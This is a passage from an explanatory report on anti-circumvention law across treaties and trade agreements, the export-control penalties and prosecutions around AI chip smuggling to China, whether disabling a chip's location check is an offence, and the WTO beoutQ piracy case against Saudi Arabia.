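| The same measures deter smugglers who use shell companies | Low | The firms studied were established businesses that regulators could find |
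| Personal liability deters managers more than company fines | Low | Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical questions |
| Bans on selling tools keep established firms out of the market | Moderate | Courts have closed or blocked several products, but nobody has counted those that companies never developed |

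## How treaties and trade agreements spread anti-circumvention law

A modchip seller can avoid American law by working from a country that has no similar law, so copyright owners want every country to have one. The main treaty for this purpose is the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted it in December 1996, and it took effect in 2002. It had 119 parties by August 2026.

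### What Article 11 requires

Article 11 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty requires each party's law to offer "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" when someone breaks an effective "technological measure", the treaty's term for a digital lock (WIPO, 1996). The treaty does not define "adequate" or "effective". The duty covers only measures that authors use in exercising their copyright, and only insofar as the measures restrict acts that neither the author nor the law has permitted. A country can therefore argue that it need not punish someone who breaks a lock to make a copy the law allows.

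The article doesn't mention circumvention tools or prison. An earlier draft would have made countries ban devices whose main purpose or effect was circumvention, but many delegates objected and the conference dropped that requirement. Article 12, which covers removing the electronic labels that identify a work and its owner, is much more precise. It lists the forbidden acts and what the offender must know.

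Countries have implemented Article 11 differently. Australia's first law, passed in 2000, banned dealing in circumvention devices but not using them. Swiss law bars enforcement against anyone who breaks a lock solely for a lawful use. India made circumvention a crime in 2012, but only if the offender intends to infringe copyright. Under section 1201, breaking an access control can be illegal even if the use that follows is lawful.

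All four countries belong to the treaty, which has no court or panel to decide whether a member's protection is adequate. A member can also leave on one year's notice.

### The American and European models

The EU carried out the treaty through its 2001 copyright directive. Article 6 of the directive is stricter than section 1201 in some ways and looser in others:

| | Section 1201 | Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
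| Breaking an access control | Banned | Banned if the person knew, or had reason to know, what they were doing |
| Breaking a copy control | Not banned | Banned on the same condition |
| Tools and services | Banned if they meet any of three tests | Banned on similar tests; the ban extends to possessing tools for commercial purposes |
| Lawful uses | Some users may break an access control themselves | Copyright owners must give some users another way to make the lawful use |
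| Penalties | Fixed by Congress | Chosen by each member state |

If a digital lock prevents a European school from copying a film for a lesson, the copyright owner should supply a usable copy, and the EU member state must step in if the owner does not. The school is not supposed to break the lock itself. This duty covers certain uses, including teaching, access for disabled people and public security, but not criticism or parody. It also excludes works supplied on demand over the internet under a contract, which is how most people now watch films.

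Computer programs come under a separate, weaker directive. It bans commercial dealing in a tool only if its "sole intended purpose" is circumvention, and it does not ban circumvention itself. Nintendo could rely on the stricter copyright directive against PC Box because a video game contains pictures and sound as well as code. An AI chip's firmware is only a program, so the weaker directive would probably apply. A dealer whose patch could also repair a faulty chip would then have a good defence.

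### How a trade agreement changed Australian law

American negotiators did not get the text they wanted in Geneva, but in trade agreements they could offer access to the American market in return for stricter rules. The agreement with Australia replaced a rule that the country's highest court had just applied in favour of a modchip seller.

The seller, Stevens, fitted modchips to PlayStation consoles in Sydney. Sony gave each genuine game disc a code that ordinary CD burners could not copy, and the console rejected any disc without the right code for its region. This blocked pirated games, but also backup copies and genuine games from other regions. Australia's competition regulator took part in the case because it thought the lock interfered with lawful imports.

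Australian law then defined a TPM as a device designed to "prevent or inhibit" copyright infringement. Sony argued that its lock inhibited infringement because a copy that would not play had no market value. In *Stevens v. Sony* (2005), the High Court disagreed because the infringement took place when someone copied the disc, and the lock did nothing to make copying harder. Sony also argued that playing a pirated disc created another illegal copy in the console's memory. The court held that this temporary copy did not count because nobody could reproduce the game from that memory without extra hardware. Stevens was not liable for selling the modchips.

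Australia had already promised the United States, in a trade agreement signed in May 2004, that it would protect any technology that "controls access" to a work, whether or not it prevents copying. It had until the start of 2007 to comply, and Parliament passed the necessary changes in December 2006. A lock that stops pirated games from playing now qualifies as a TPM, so a dealer in Stevens's position would probably lose. In 2010, Nintendo won a case under the new provisions against an Australian seller of game-copying cartridges.

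The new law also banned breaking access controls, which the old one had allowed, but Parliament limited which locks it protects. The law does not protect a region lock to the extent that it stops Australians from playing genuine copies bought abroad. It also does not protect a lock on a machine's software to the extent that the lock restricts which other goods people use with the machine. A company like Lexmark would therefore find it hard to use the law to keep rival toner cartridges out of its printers.

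### North America and the Pacific

Article 20.66 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, follows the same model. Each country must ban breaking access controls and selling tools for doing so, with criminal penalties for people who act wilfully and for profit. A violation must also be grounds for a lawsuit, independent of any copyright infringement. American negotiators wrote something close to Callahan's reading of section 1201 into a trade agreement, although American courts still disagree about that reading.

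The USMCA allows only certain exceptions, including one for governments. A country may exempt its own employees, agents and contractors when they circumvent a restriction for law enforcement, intelligence or "essential security". The Australian agreement has a similar clause.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership would have extended these rules to 12 countries, including Japan and Vietnam. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the other 11 renamed the agreement the CPTPP and kept most of it, but suspended its clauses on digital locks and encrypted pay-TV signals. This suggests that several of them had accepted the clauses mainly to get concessions from the United States. The suspension left national laws in place, and CPTPP members must still join the WIPO treaty.

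### How the United States enforces these promises

Only governments can bring cases against each other under the USMCA's general dispute procedure, so Nintendo could not use it to challenge a Canadian law. If a panel finds a violation and the losing country doesn't fix it, the winner can withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar procedure, but its 1994 intellectual-property agreement, TRIPS, predates the WIPO treaty by two years and has no anti-circumvention clause. Legalizing circumvention would not by itself violate TRIPS, but a WTO member would still have to act against copyright piracy, the subject of a 2020 ruling on Saudi Arabia.

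The United States can also apply pressure without going to a panel. Under a procedure called Special 301, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reviews other countries' protection of intellectual property every year. The legal basis is section 182 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to National Law Review's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). USTR puts countries whose protection it finds inadequate on a Watch List or a Priority Watch List. It can name the worst a "Priority Foreign Country", and then has 30 days to decide whether to open an investigation under section 301 of the same Act, as KPMG's *USTR releases 2026 “Special 301 Report” on IP rights* (2026) explains. The investigation can end in tariffs.

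In April 2026, USTR (2026) named Vietnam a Priority Foreign Country and added the European Union to the Watch List. Its complaints about trading partners included the online sale of modchips and game copiers, according to Piracy Monitor's *USTR 2026 Special 301 report details IPR concerns*.

A country on one of the lower lists faces few consequences. In 2025 USTR threatened enforcement actions against countries that did not address its concerns, but it had taken none of them by the time of the 2026 report, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Vietnam Could Face Section 301 Probe Over IPR Concerns*. A listing may still worry a government that hopes to negotiate better access to the American market.

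### Canada's exceptions for repair and compatibility

Canada signed the WIPO treaty in 1997 but did not ban circumvention until 2012. According to openparliament.ca, law professor Michael Geist told a parliamentary committee that the United States had pressed Canada to adopt those rules, which he considered among the most restrictive in the world. He argued that Canada could add exceptions and still meet its international obligations.

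Parliament did so in 2024 by passing two private members' bills, which became law on 7 November (Rosborough, *Canada Enacts Bills Advancing the Right to Repair*). Bill C-244 lets people break a lock if their sole purpose is to maintain, repair or diagnose a product. Bill C-294 lets them break one in certain circumstances to make a program, or the device containing it, work with other products. The repair campaigners iFixit called Canada the first country to loosen digital-lock law for repair at the federal level (Techdirt, *Good News*, 2024). The United States had already allowed many repairs, but only through temporary exemptions from the Librarian of Congress.

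The repair exception covers owners and the technicians they hire. It does not cover a business that mainly offers to break locks without repairing anything, according to Bennett Jones' *From Agriculture to Autos What Right to Repair Means for Business*. Parliament left the ban on selling tools for breaking locks largely in place, so a Canadian farmer may have a right to unlock a tractor but no legal way to buy the software to do it.

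Even these modest changes may conflict with the USMCA. CIPPIC (2025), a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, told the Canadian government that the reforms were incompatible with Article 20.66 and asked it to renegotiate. In its *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026), IIPA, a coalition of American copyright industries, complained that the reforms had removed protection from TPMs and asked USTR to keep Canada on the Watch List.

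USTR kept Canada there, though the coalition had also complained about other things, including a Canadian law on streaming services. Canada also has a reasonable defence. Article 20.66 allows further exceptions for noninfringing uses if a legislative or administrative proceeding produces substantial evidence that people need them. The hearings on the two bills might satisfy that condition. No USMCA panel appears to have ruled on the question.

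### Proposals to repeal the bans

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, wants Canada to go much further. He has urged the government to retaliate against American technology companies by repealing the laws that stop users and rival firms from breaking digital locks, according to The Logic's *Trump’s tariffs open the door to repealing anti-circumvention laws, says ‘Enshittification’ author*. Canadian companies could then sell tools for unlocking American phones and tractors. In January 2026 he gave the keynote address to a meeting of senior technology officials from Canada's federal ministries. *Disenshittification Nation* (Doctorow, 2026) presents the address as a plan for defending the country against President Trump.

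Doctorow claims that countries everywhere passed these laws in exchange for tariff-free access to the American market. If the United States imposes tariffs anyway, he argues, they have no reason to keep the laws. This overstates the history, because the EU wrote Article 6 without a free-trade agreement with the United States. But his argument about incentives is good, because a tariff deters repeal only if a country can avoid the tariff by keeping its law. In November 2026, USTR proposed section 301 tariffs on 14 economies that produce about 65% of foreign GDP, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*. The stated reason was excess industrial capacity, so none of those economies could escape the tariff by protecting digital locks.

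No government, including Canada's, appears to have promised repeal or introduced a bill for it by December 2026. When the United States imposed another round of tariffs that year, Canada responded with tariffs of up to 50% on C$27.6 billion of goods, according to Law360's *Canada To Hit US With Retaliatory Tariffs, 'Dollar For Dollar'*.

Outright repeal would violate the USMCA. It would also violate Article 11 of the WIPO treaty unless Canada left that treaty. A less drastic option is a rule like India's or Switzerland's, which would give Canada a stronger case under Article 11 but probably not under the USMCA.

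### Enforcement remains a national decision

A treaty can oblige a government to pass a law against circumvention, but making the government enforce it is much harder. Article 14 of the WIPO treaty requires procedures that "permit effective action" against copyright infringement, which a country can provide without ever prosecuting a modchip dealer. TRIPS expressly leaves members free to divide resources between intellectual property and other law enforcement as they choose. In the condition for circumvention, a treaty can therefore lead to a large F even if p stays close to zero because the police rarely enforce the law.

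China joined the WIPO treaty in 2007 and bans circumvention in its copyright law, but the law exempts security testing, encryption research, and state bodies carrying out official duties under administrative, supervisory or judicial procedures. A government laboratory that studied the encryption on an American chip might therefore commit no offence in China. Article 11 of the treaty also would not oblige China to punish someone who only faked a chip's location, because a location check does not protect an author's work.

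## Export-control penalties and the smuggling of AI chips

American export-control law applies to the chip itself, wherever it goes, so it doesn't depend on China passing or enforcing a similar statute. A Malaysian company that resells an American chip to a Chinese buyer can break American law without dealing with anyone in the United States.

### How the law follows a chip abroad

The Commerce Department's BIS decides which items need a licence for which destinations, users and uses. Sending a chip out of the United States is an *export*, sending it from one foreign country to another is a *re-export*, and handing it to a different user within the same foreign country is an *in-country transfer*. Any of the three may need a licence, so a company that lawfully received a chip in Singapore may need new permission to send it to Shanghai.

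Many advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The *foreign direct product rule* extends American law to some goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from them. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out several versions of the rule, which cover different products, destinations and buyers. The version for advanced computing applies worldwide. A chip it covers stays under American control after someone builds it into a server, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

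Some violations depend on what a person knew. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts" (quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement). BIS advises exporters to look for "red flags", such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product, and to resolve them before shipping. An exporter that sees no red flags can generally rely on what its customer says. A failed location check could therefore give the seller a red flag to resolve before its next shipment to that customer, even if no law punished the person who caused the failure.

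### Fines, prison and blacklists

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets much higher penalties than section 1201. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a person who wilfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and forfeits the goods and the proceeds. BIS can also impose a civil fine per violation of up to $300,000 (about $374,000 by 2025, after inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an unlicensed export, BIS generally doesn't have to prove that the exporter knew it was breaking the law.

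The maximum civil fine grows with the value of the transaction, so a smuggler can't dismiss it as easily as $2,500 per device. Suppose he expects to make $1.2 million on a transaction worth $3 million. The maximum civil fine is $6 million, so fines alone would deter him if his chance of paying one were above 20%. Prison and forfeiture lower that threshold. But if he works through a shell company with no assets, BIS may never collect the fine, so the amount he expects to pay if caught is close to zero.

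BIS can also cut a company off from American technology. A *denial order* bars a named person from taking part in exports of controlled items or from obtaining them. BIS can issue one as a punishment or to prevent an imminent violation. The *Entity List* names companies and other organizations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and BIS doesn't have to prove a violation before listing them. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods, which BIS usually refuses to grant. A committee of several government departments adds names by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously, according to BIS (2024).

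The owner of a listed company can try to avoid the restrictions by setting up a new company. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that change for a year.

For a company that relies on American parts, losing access to them can be far worse than a fine. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, agreed in 2017 to pay penalties for illegal shipments to Iran, then broke the terms of the settlement. BIS imposed a denial order in April 2018, and within weeks ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow.

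### What companies have paid

Some of the largest settlements vary enormously when compared with the value of the trade:

| Company | Trade | Penalty | Penalty divided by trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017) | $32 million of American goods sent to Iran | $892 million, plus $300 million suspended | 28 |
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion of hard drives sold to Huawei | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence (2025) | $45 million of chip-design products sold to a Chinese military university | $141 million | 3.1 |
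| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million of chip-making equipment sent to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker | $252 million | 2 |

ZTE's ratio of penalty to sales is misleadingly high, because the company was also punished for other shipments and for deceiving investigators. Seagate's fine was only about a quarter of the sales involved, but BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice the profit from them. Applied Materials paid twice the value of the trade, the civil maximum. A fine that is only a fraction of sales, like Seagate's, deters a company only if its profit margin is small or its chance of being caught is high.

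None of these cases concerned AI chips, and all four companies were large businesses that wanted to keep trading with the United States. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it had increased export penalties eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). A few large settlements could account for most of that increase, so it doesn't show that a typical smuggler faces a greater risk.

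### Whether disabling a location check is an offence

Export law mainly punishes people for moving a chip without permission, or for dealing in one they know was moved illegally. It has no general ban on breaking a technical restriction. For example, engineers at a Malaysian data centre that lawfully holds 1,000 chips could disable the location check without moving the chips.

The most relevant text is the ban on evasion in BIS's *Part 764*, which forbids any action taken "with intent to evade" the export statute, the regulations or a licence. Rewriting firmware is certainly an action, but the ban applies only if the engineers intend to evade a legal requirement, not just a technical restriction. If they plan to send the chips to China, disabling the check is probably evasion even before the chips leave. If they only want to stop Nvidia from monitoring their network, and no rule or licence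 requires the check, disabling it does not evade a legal requirement.

If Commerce had made a working check a condition of the licence, it would not have to prove intent, because Part 764 forbids any act contrary to a licence.

Faking a location may be easier to punish than switching off the location check. Part 764 bans giving BIS false information, directly or through another person, during an investigation or in connection with a required report. The engineers could be liable if they sent Nvidia a false location and Nvidia passed it on in such a report, even if the chips had never moved. Switching off the check sends no false information, although it might conceal a material fact.

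A person who buys a smuggled chip and then disables its location check faces greater legal risk, because Part 764 already forbids buying, using or concealing an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. Part 764 does not ban trafficking in circumvention tools, so to punish someone who sells software for disabling the check, prosecutors would have to connect the software to an illegal transfer or a breached licence. This reading is inferred from the wording of Part 764, which no court appears to have applied to a location check.

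### From a lawful sale to a Chinese data centre

A diversion often starts with a sale that looks legal to the manufacturer. The buyer lies about who will use the chips, and a chain of intermediaries moves them to China.

| Step | Who could be charged | What prosecutors would allege |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a server maker | Usually nobody | Knowledge of a planned diversion, including deliberate avoidance of the facts |
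| A front company orders servers and claims to be the user | Its owner, and any employee of the server maker who helps | False statements and conspiracy |
| A warehouse removes the labels and repacks the servers | Anyone there who knows the plan | Concealment and conspiracy |
| A freight company takes them to Hong Kong or mainland China | Whoever arranged it, and the freight company if it knew | Unlicensed export or re-export, and smuggling |
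| A Chinese company installs them | The buyer | Buying or using chips with knowledge of the violation |

The buyer, who funds the scheme, is the hardest person to arrest because China does not extradite its citizens. Prosecutors therefore mostly catch the people who move the chips. Other countries can also prosecute intermediaries under their own laws. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about the final destination of AI servers, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

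### The prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper had already produced guilty pleas when the Justice Department announced it in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The network used buyers who hid the real customer. Workers in American warehouses allegedly relabelled the chips with an invented brand, and the shipping papers described them as generic computer parts.

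Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia technology company, with conspiring to violate export law. They charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods. They alleged that Yuan helped organize sham inspections to mislead officials about where the chips were going. These charges were allegations, unlike Hsu's admissions.

On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Smuggling the chip remained a crime, but approved customers would have less reason to pay a smuggler for it.

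In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida indicted four people over a smaller scheme. Prosecutors allege that the group bought chips through a company that claimed to deal in property and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and Chinese companies wired the group about $3.9 million. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten computers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s. The charges included export violations, smuggling and money laundering.

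The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, along with another employee and a contractor. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers as a front for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million worth of them went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

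The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors, and used a hair dryer to move labels from the real machines to the dummies. The June draft of the Chip Security Act would accept audits and inventories, which this trick can defeat if the inspector only reads labels. A dummy server could not return the signed reply that a location check requires. The US government has reportedly also hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

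By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Legal 500's account of a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer in Singapore, rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal reports that it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years. Megaspeed denies the allegation that it diverted some of them to China, and the joint statement announced no charges against it.

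Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time, its first additions in more than a year, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

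The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed earlier but Commerce had not. If those four were on the committee that votes on listings, they should have had a majority, so the delay may have been in getting the case to a vote. One of the six companies was Apex, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex had lent money to a Megaspeed affiliate. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the listing, according to Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026).

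Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the White House, said the listing would have no effect because it did not invoke the foreign direct product rule. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his argument that, without that rule, Megaspeed could still buy chips made outside the United States. His objection seems too strong for the most advanced chips, since the worldwide version of the rule covers them anyway. It could matter more for other foreign-made products.

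### What Nvidia's chief executive said he knew

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted. He testified to House committee leaders in private on 1 December 2026 and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who was present at the House session, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had gone to China illegally, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

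Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged in a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a "customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

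One clear red flag, Huang said, was that Megaspeed often kept its servers in boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia's staff got the impression that it "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then stopped sales. According to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, Huang said he learned of that decision only later. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he also said he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024 and first suspected diversion "around 2025".

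Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The phrase resembles the legal definition of knowledge, but Mast was not making a legal finding. To show that Nvidia knowingly took part in a diversion, investigators would need evidence about particular sales, such as what its staff had seen before each shipment and whether they looked into it. An investigation of a customer is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the customer broke the law.

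American law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so Huang's own knowledge would not settle what the company knew either. According to lawmakers, Huang described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. If nobody clearly had the job, employees may have noticed warning signs that never reached anyone able to stop a sale. Nvidia has since said it will hire a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

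### How many chips reach China

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range is wide because they had to infer the size of a hidden trade from press reports, market listings and other indirect evidence.

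In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the previous three months despite the controls, a rate of at least $4 billion a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips, which would cost $4.2 billion at $30,000 each. The low estimate for 2024, 10,000 chips, would be worth only $300 million. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that servers worth more than that were smuggled in a few weeks of 2025. If they are right, smuggling in 2025 was well above the low estimate for 2024, although the servers' value includes more than their chips.

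Nvidia has argued that diversion is not a significant problem. After the Financial Times report, it called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition", because it services and supports only authorized ones. Smuggled chips would be less useful without that support, but a large Chinese company could hire its own engineers to maintain them. The size of the alleged orders suggests that some buyers think the chips are worth having without Nvidia's support.

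Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These figures measure rented computing, which was often legal, so adding them to smuggling estimates would confuse two different problems.

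### The November 2026 restrictions

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at both problems. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now generally need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. BIS will decide each application individually. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports identify the parties, the destination, and the number and type of chips.

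The rule lets BIS examine a buyer like Megaspeed before it receives any chips. But an applicant can lie to BIS just as it can lie to Nvidia, so the licence's effectiveness depends on how well BIS checks the applicant's claims. Smugglers can also move their front companies to countries that the rule doesn't cover. BIS can add countries, and it said it might restrict imports from those that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

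To control the renting of computing power, BIS went beyond its usual focus on shipments. An exporter needs a licence if it knows chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, and BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share their work. A data centre that later starts renting to such a customer also needs permission, even if its chips have never moved.

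A location check would not detect this violation, because the chip stays at its approved address while a customer in China uses it over the internet. BIS instead expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre investigates its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping.

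## Pressure on states that sponsor or shelter circumvention

Export penalties worked on ZTE because the company could not operate without American parts. A government that breaks a technical restriction, or protects someone who does, is harder to punish because it can ignore a fine, refuse to hand over a suspect and rewrite its own law. Other governments usually have to rely on pressure through criminal charges that may never reach trial, negotiated promises, tariffs and sanctions.

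### Why ordinary penalties stop at a government

Under *sovereign immunity*, courts in one country generally refuse to hear cases against the government of another. American law makes some exceptions, such as for lawsuits over a government's commercial activity or certain injuries it causes in the United States. Hacking can fall outside these exceptions. An American living in Maryland sued Ethiopia, alleging that it had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his internet calls. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the exception for injuries applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly run the operation from abroad.

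Private contractors have less protection from lawsuits than the governments that hire them. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus for breaking into phones. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO, but not the governments that had used Pegasus, over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were governments, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge cut this to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

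Criminal charges against foreign officials raise separate problems. When the United States first charged Chinese officers with hacking, Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote that American courts were "all over the place" on whether such defendants have immunity. He also thought prosecutors would struggle to prove the charges without revealing how the United States spies on China.

American courts have rarely had to resolve these questions, because China and Russia forbid the extradition of their own citizens. An officer who travels abroad is easier to arrest. Xu Yanjun, of China's Ministry of State Security, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet an engineer from an American aircraft-engine maker. Belgian police arrested him, Belgium extradited him, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal trade secrets. The United States returned him to China in a prisoner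 exchange in November 2024.

A government's police and courts are also unlikely to pursue its own agencies. If the law is still an obstacle, the government can exempt those agencies, as section 1201 does for American ones, or withdraw legal protection from foreign owners.

A government may break a restriction itself, using its own officers or laboratories. It may also *sponsor* circumvention by paying, directing or equipping someone else to do it, or *tolerate* it by leaving a known offender alone. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people acting on its instructions, but not normally for private criminals. However, if it has promised other countries that it will prosecute those criminals, its failure to act is itself a breach. Toleration is therefore often easier to prove than sponsorship, because the accuser needs to show only that the government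 had good evidence and did nothing.

### What Saudi Arabia did about beoutQ

Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. It also blocked beIN, a Qatari broadcaster that held the regional rights to the Premier League and the World Cup. That August, a pirate service called beoutQ began selling boxes and subscriptions that carried beIN's channels under beoutQ's logo. beIN scrambled its signal, so beoutQ first had to obtain an unscrambled picture. Digital TV Europe's *beIN slams persistent piracy menace* (2019) reports that beIN gave up its Formula 1 rights, blaming piracy, and cut a fifth of its staff.

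In October 2018, Qatar brought a WTO case (DS567) alleging that Saudi Arabia had violated TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual-property agreement. Article 61 of TRIPS requires criminal penalties for wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale.

Saudi law already banned this kind of piracy, including the sale of illegal decoders. But according to the WTO panel's report, rulings by the country's copyright committee took effect only with political approval. The law originally gave the power to approve them to a minister. Saudi Arabia said it had since transferred that power to a board with 12 government representatives and three other members.

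The panel concluded that the evidence, unless Saudi Arabia rebutted it, was enough to show that beoutQ's operators were subject to Saudi criminal law. Prominent Saudis had promoted the service, which was aimed at the Saudi market and used satellites belonging to Arabsat, a regional operator based in Riyadh. A Saudi company, Selevision, had helped distribute it. beIN produced evidence that the head of Selevision's parent company had used his credit card to pay an American firm that delivered content for beoutQ's website. Saudi Arabia did not dispute the evidence about Selevision.

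Qatar also offered a statement from a witness who claimed to know how beoutQ worked, and asked for extra measures to protect his identity. Saudi Arabia objected to the suggestion that he was in danger and refused to receive the statement, and the panel decided the case without reading it.

The panel found that Saudi officials had promoted public screenings of beoutQ's pirated broadcasts, though it did not find that the government owned, paid for or ran beoutQ. Both the government and Arabsat denied any involvement. During the 2018 World Cup, a ministry announced 294 public screens in parks and squares, and several local governments posted advertisements that included images of beoutQ's broadcasts. Saudi Arabia replied that its government did not promote such screenings, but the panel was unconvinced because a state is responsible for what its local authorities do.

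### The ruling and the settlement

The panel ruled in June 2020 that Saudi Arabia had violated TRIPS by failing to apply criminal penalties to beoutQ. It also found a violation in Saudi measures against sympathizing with Qatar, which had in effect prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to bring a civil case.

Saudi Arabia relied on a clause in TRIPS that lets a country take action it considers necessary for its "essential security interests" during a war or other international emergency. The panel agreed that the break with Qatar was an emergency. It then asked whether each violation had a plausible connection to Saudi Arabia's stated aim of protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. The panel found a connection for denying lawyers to beIN, because Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact with Qataris. It found none for the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because Saudi authorities could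 have brought charges without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy had also harmed many organizations outside the dispute, including European football's governing body, UEFA.

The test is lenient, and Saudi Arabia failed it partly because it never explained how piracy made the country safer. A government that broke the hardware restrictions on foreign chips to supply its army could give a much more plausible explanation.

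Saudi Arabia and Qatar both claimed to have won. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia committed to fighting copyright piracy* stated that the panel had fully accepted the national security defence, but the panel had accepted it for only one of the two violations. Saudi Arabia nevertheless appealed on 28 July. *Saudi Arabia seeks to appeal its loss before the WTO*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, pointed out that Saudi Arabia would have had nothing to appeal if the panel had vindicated it.

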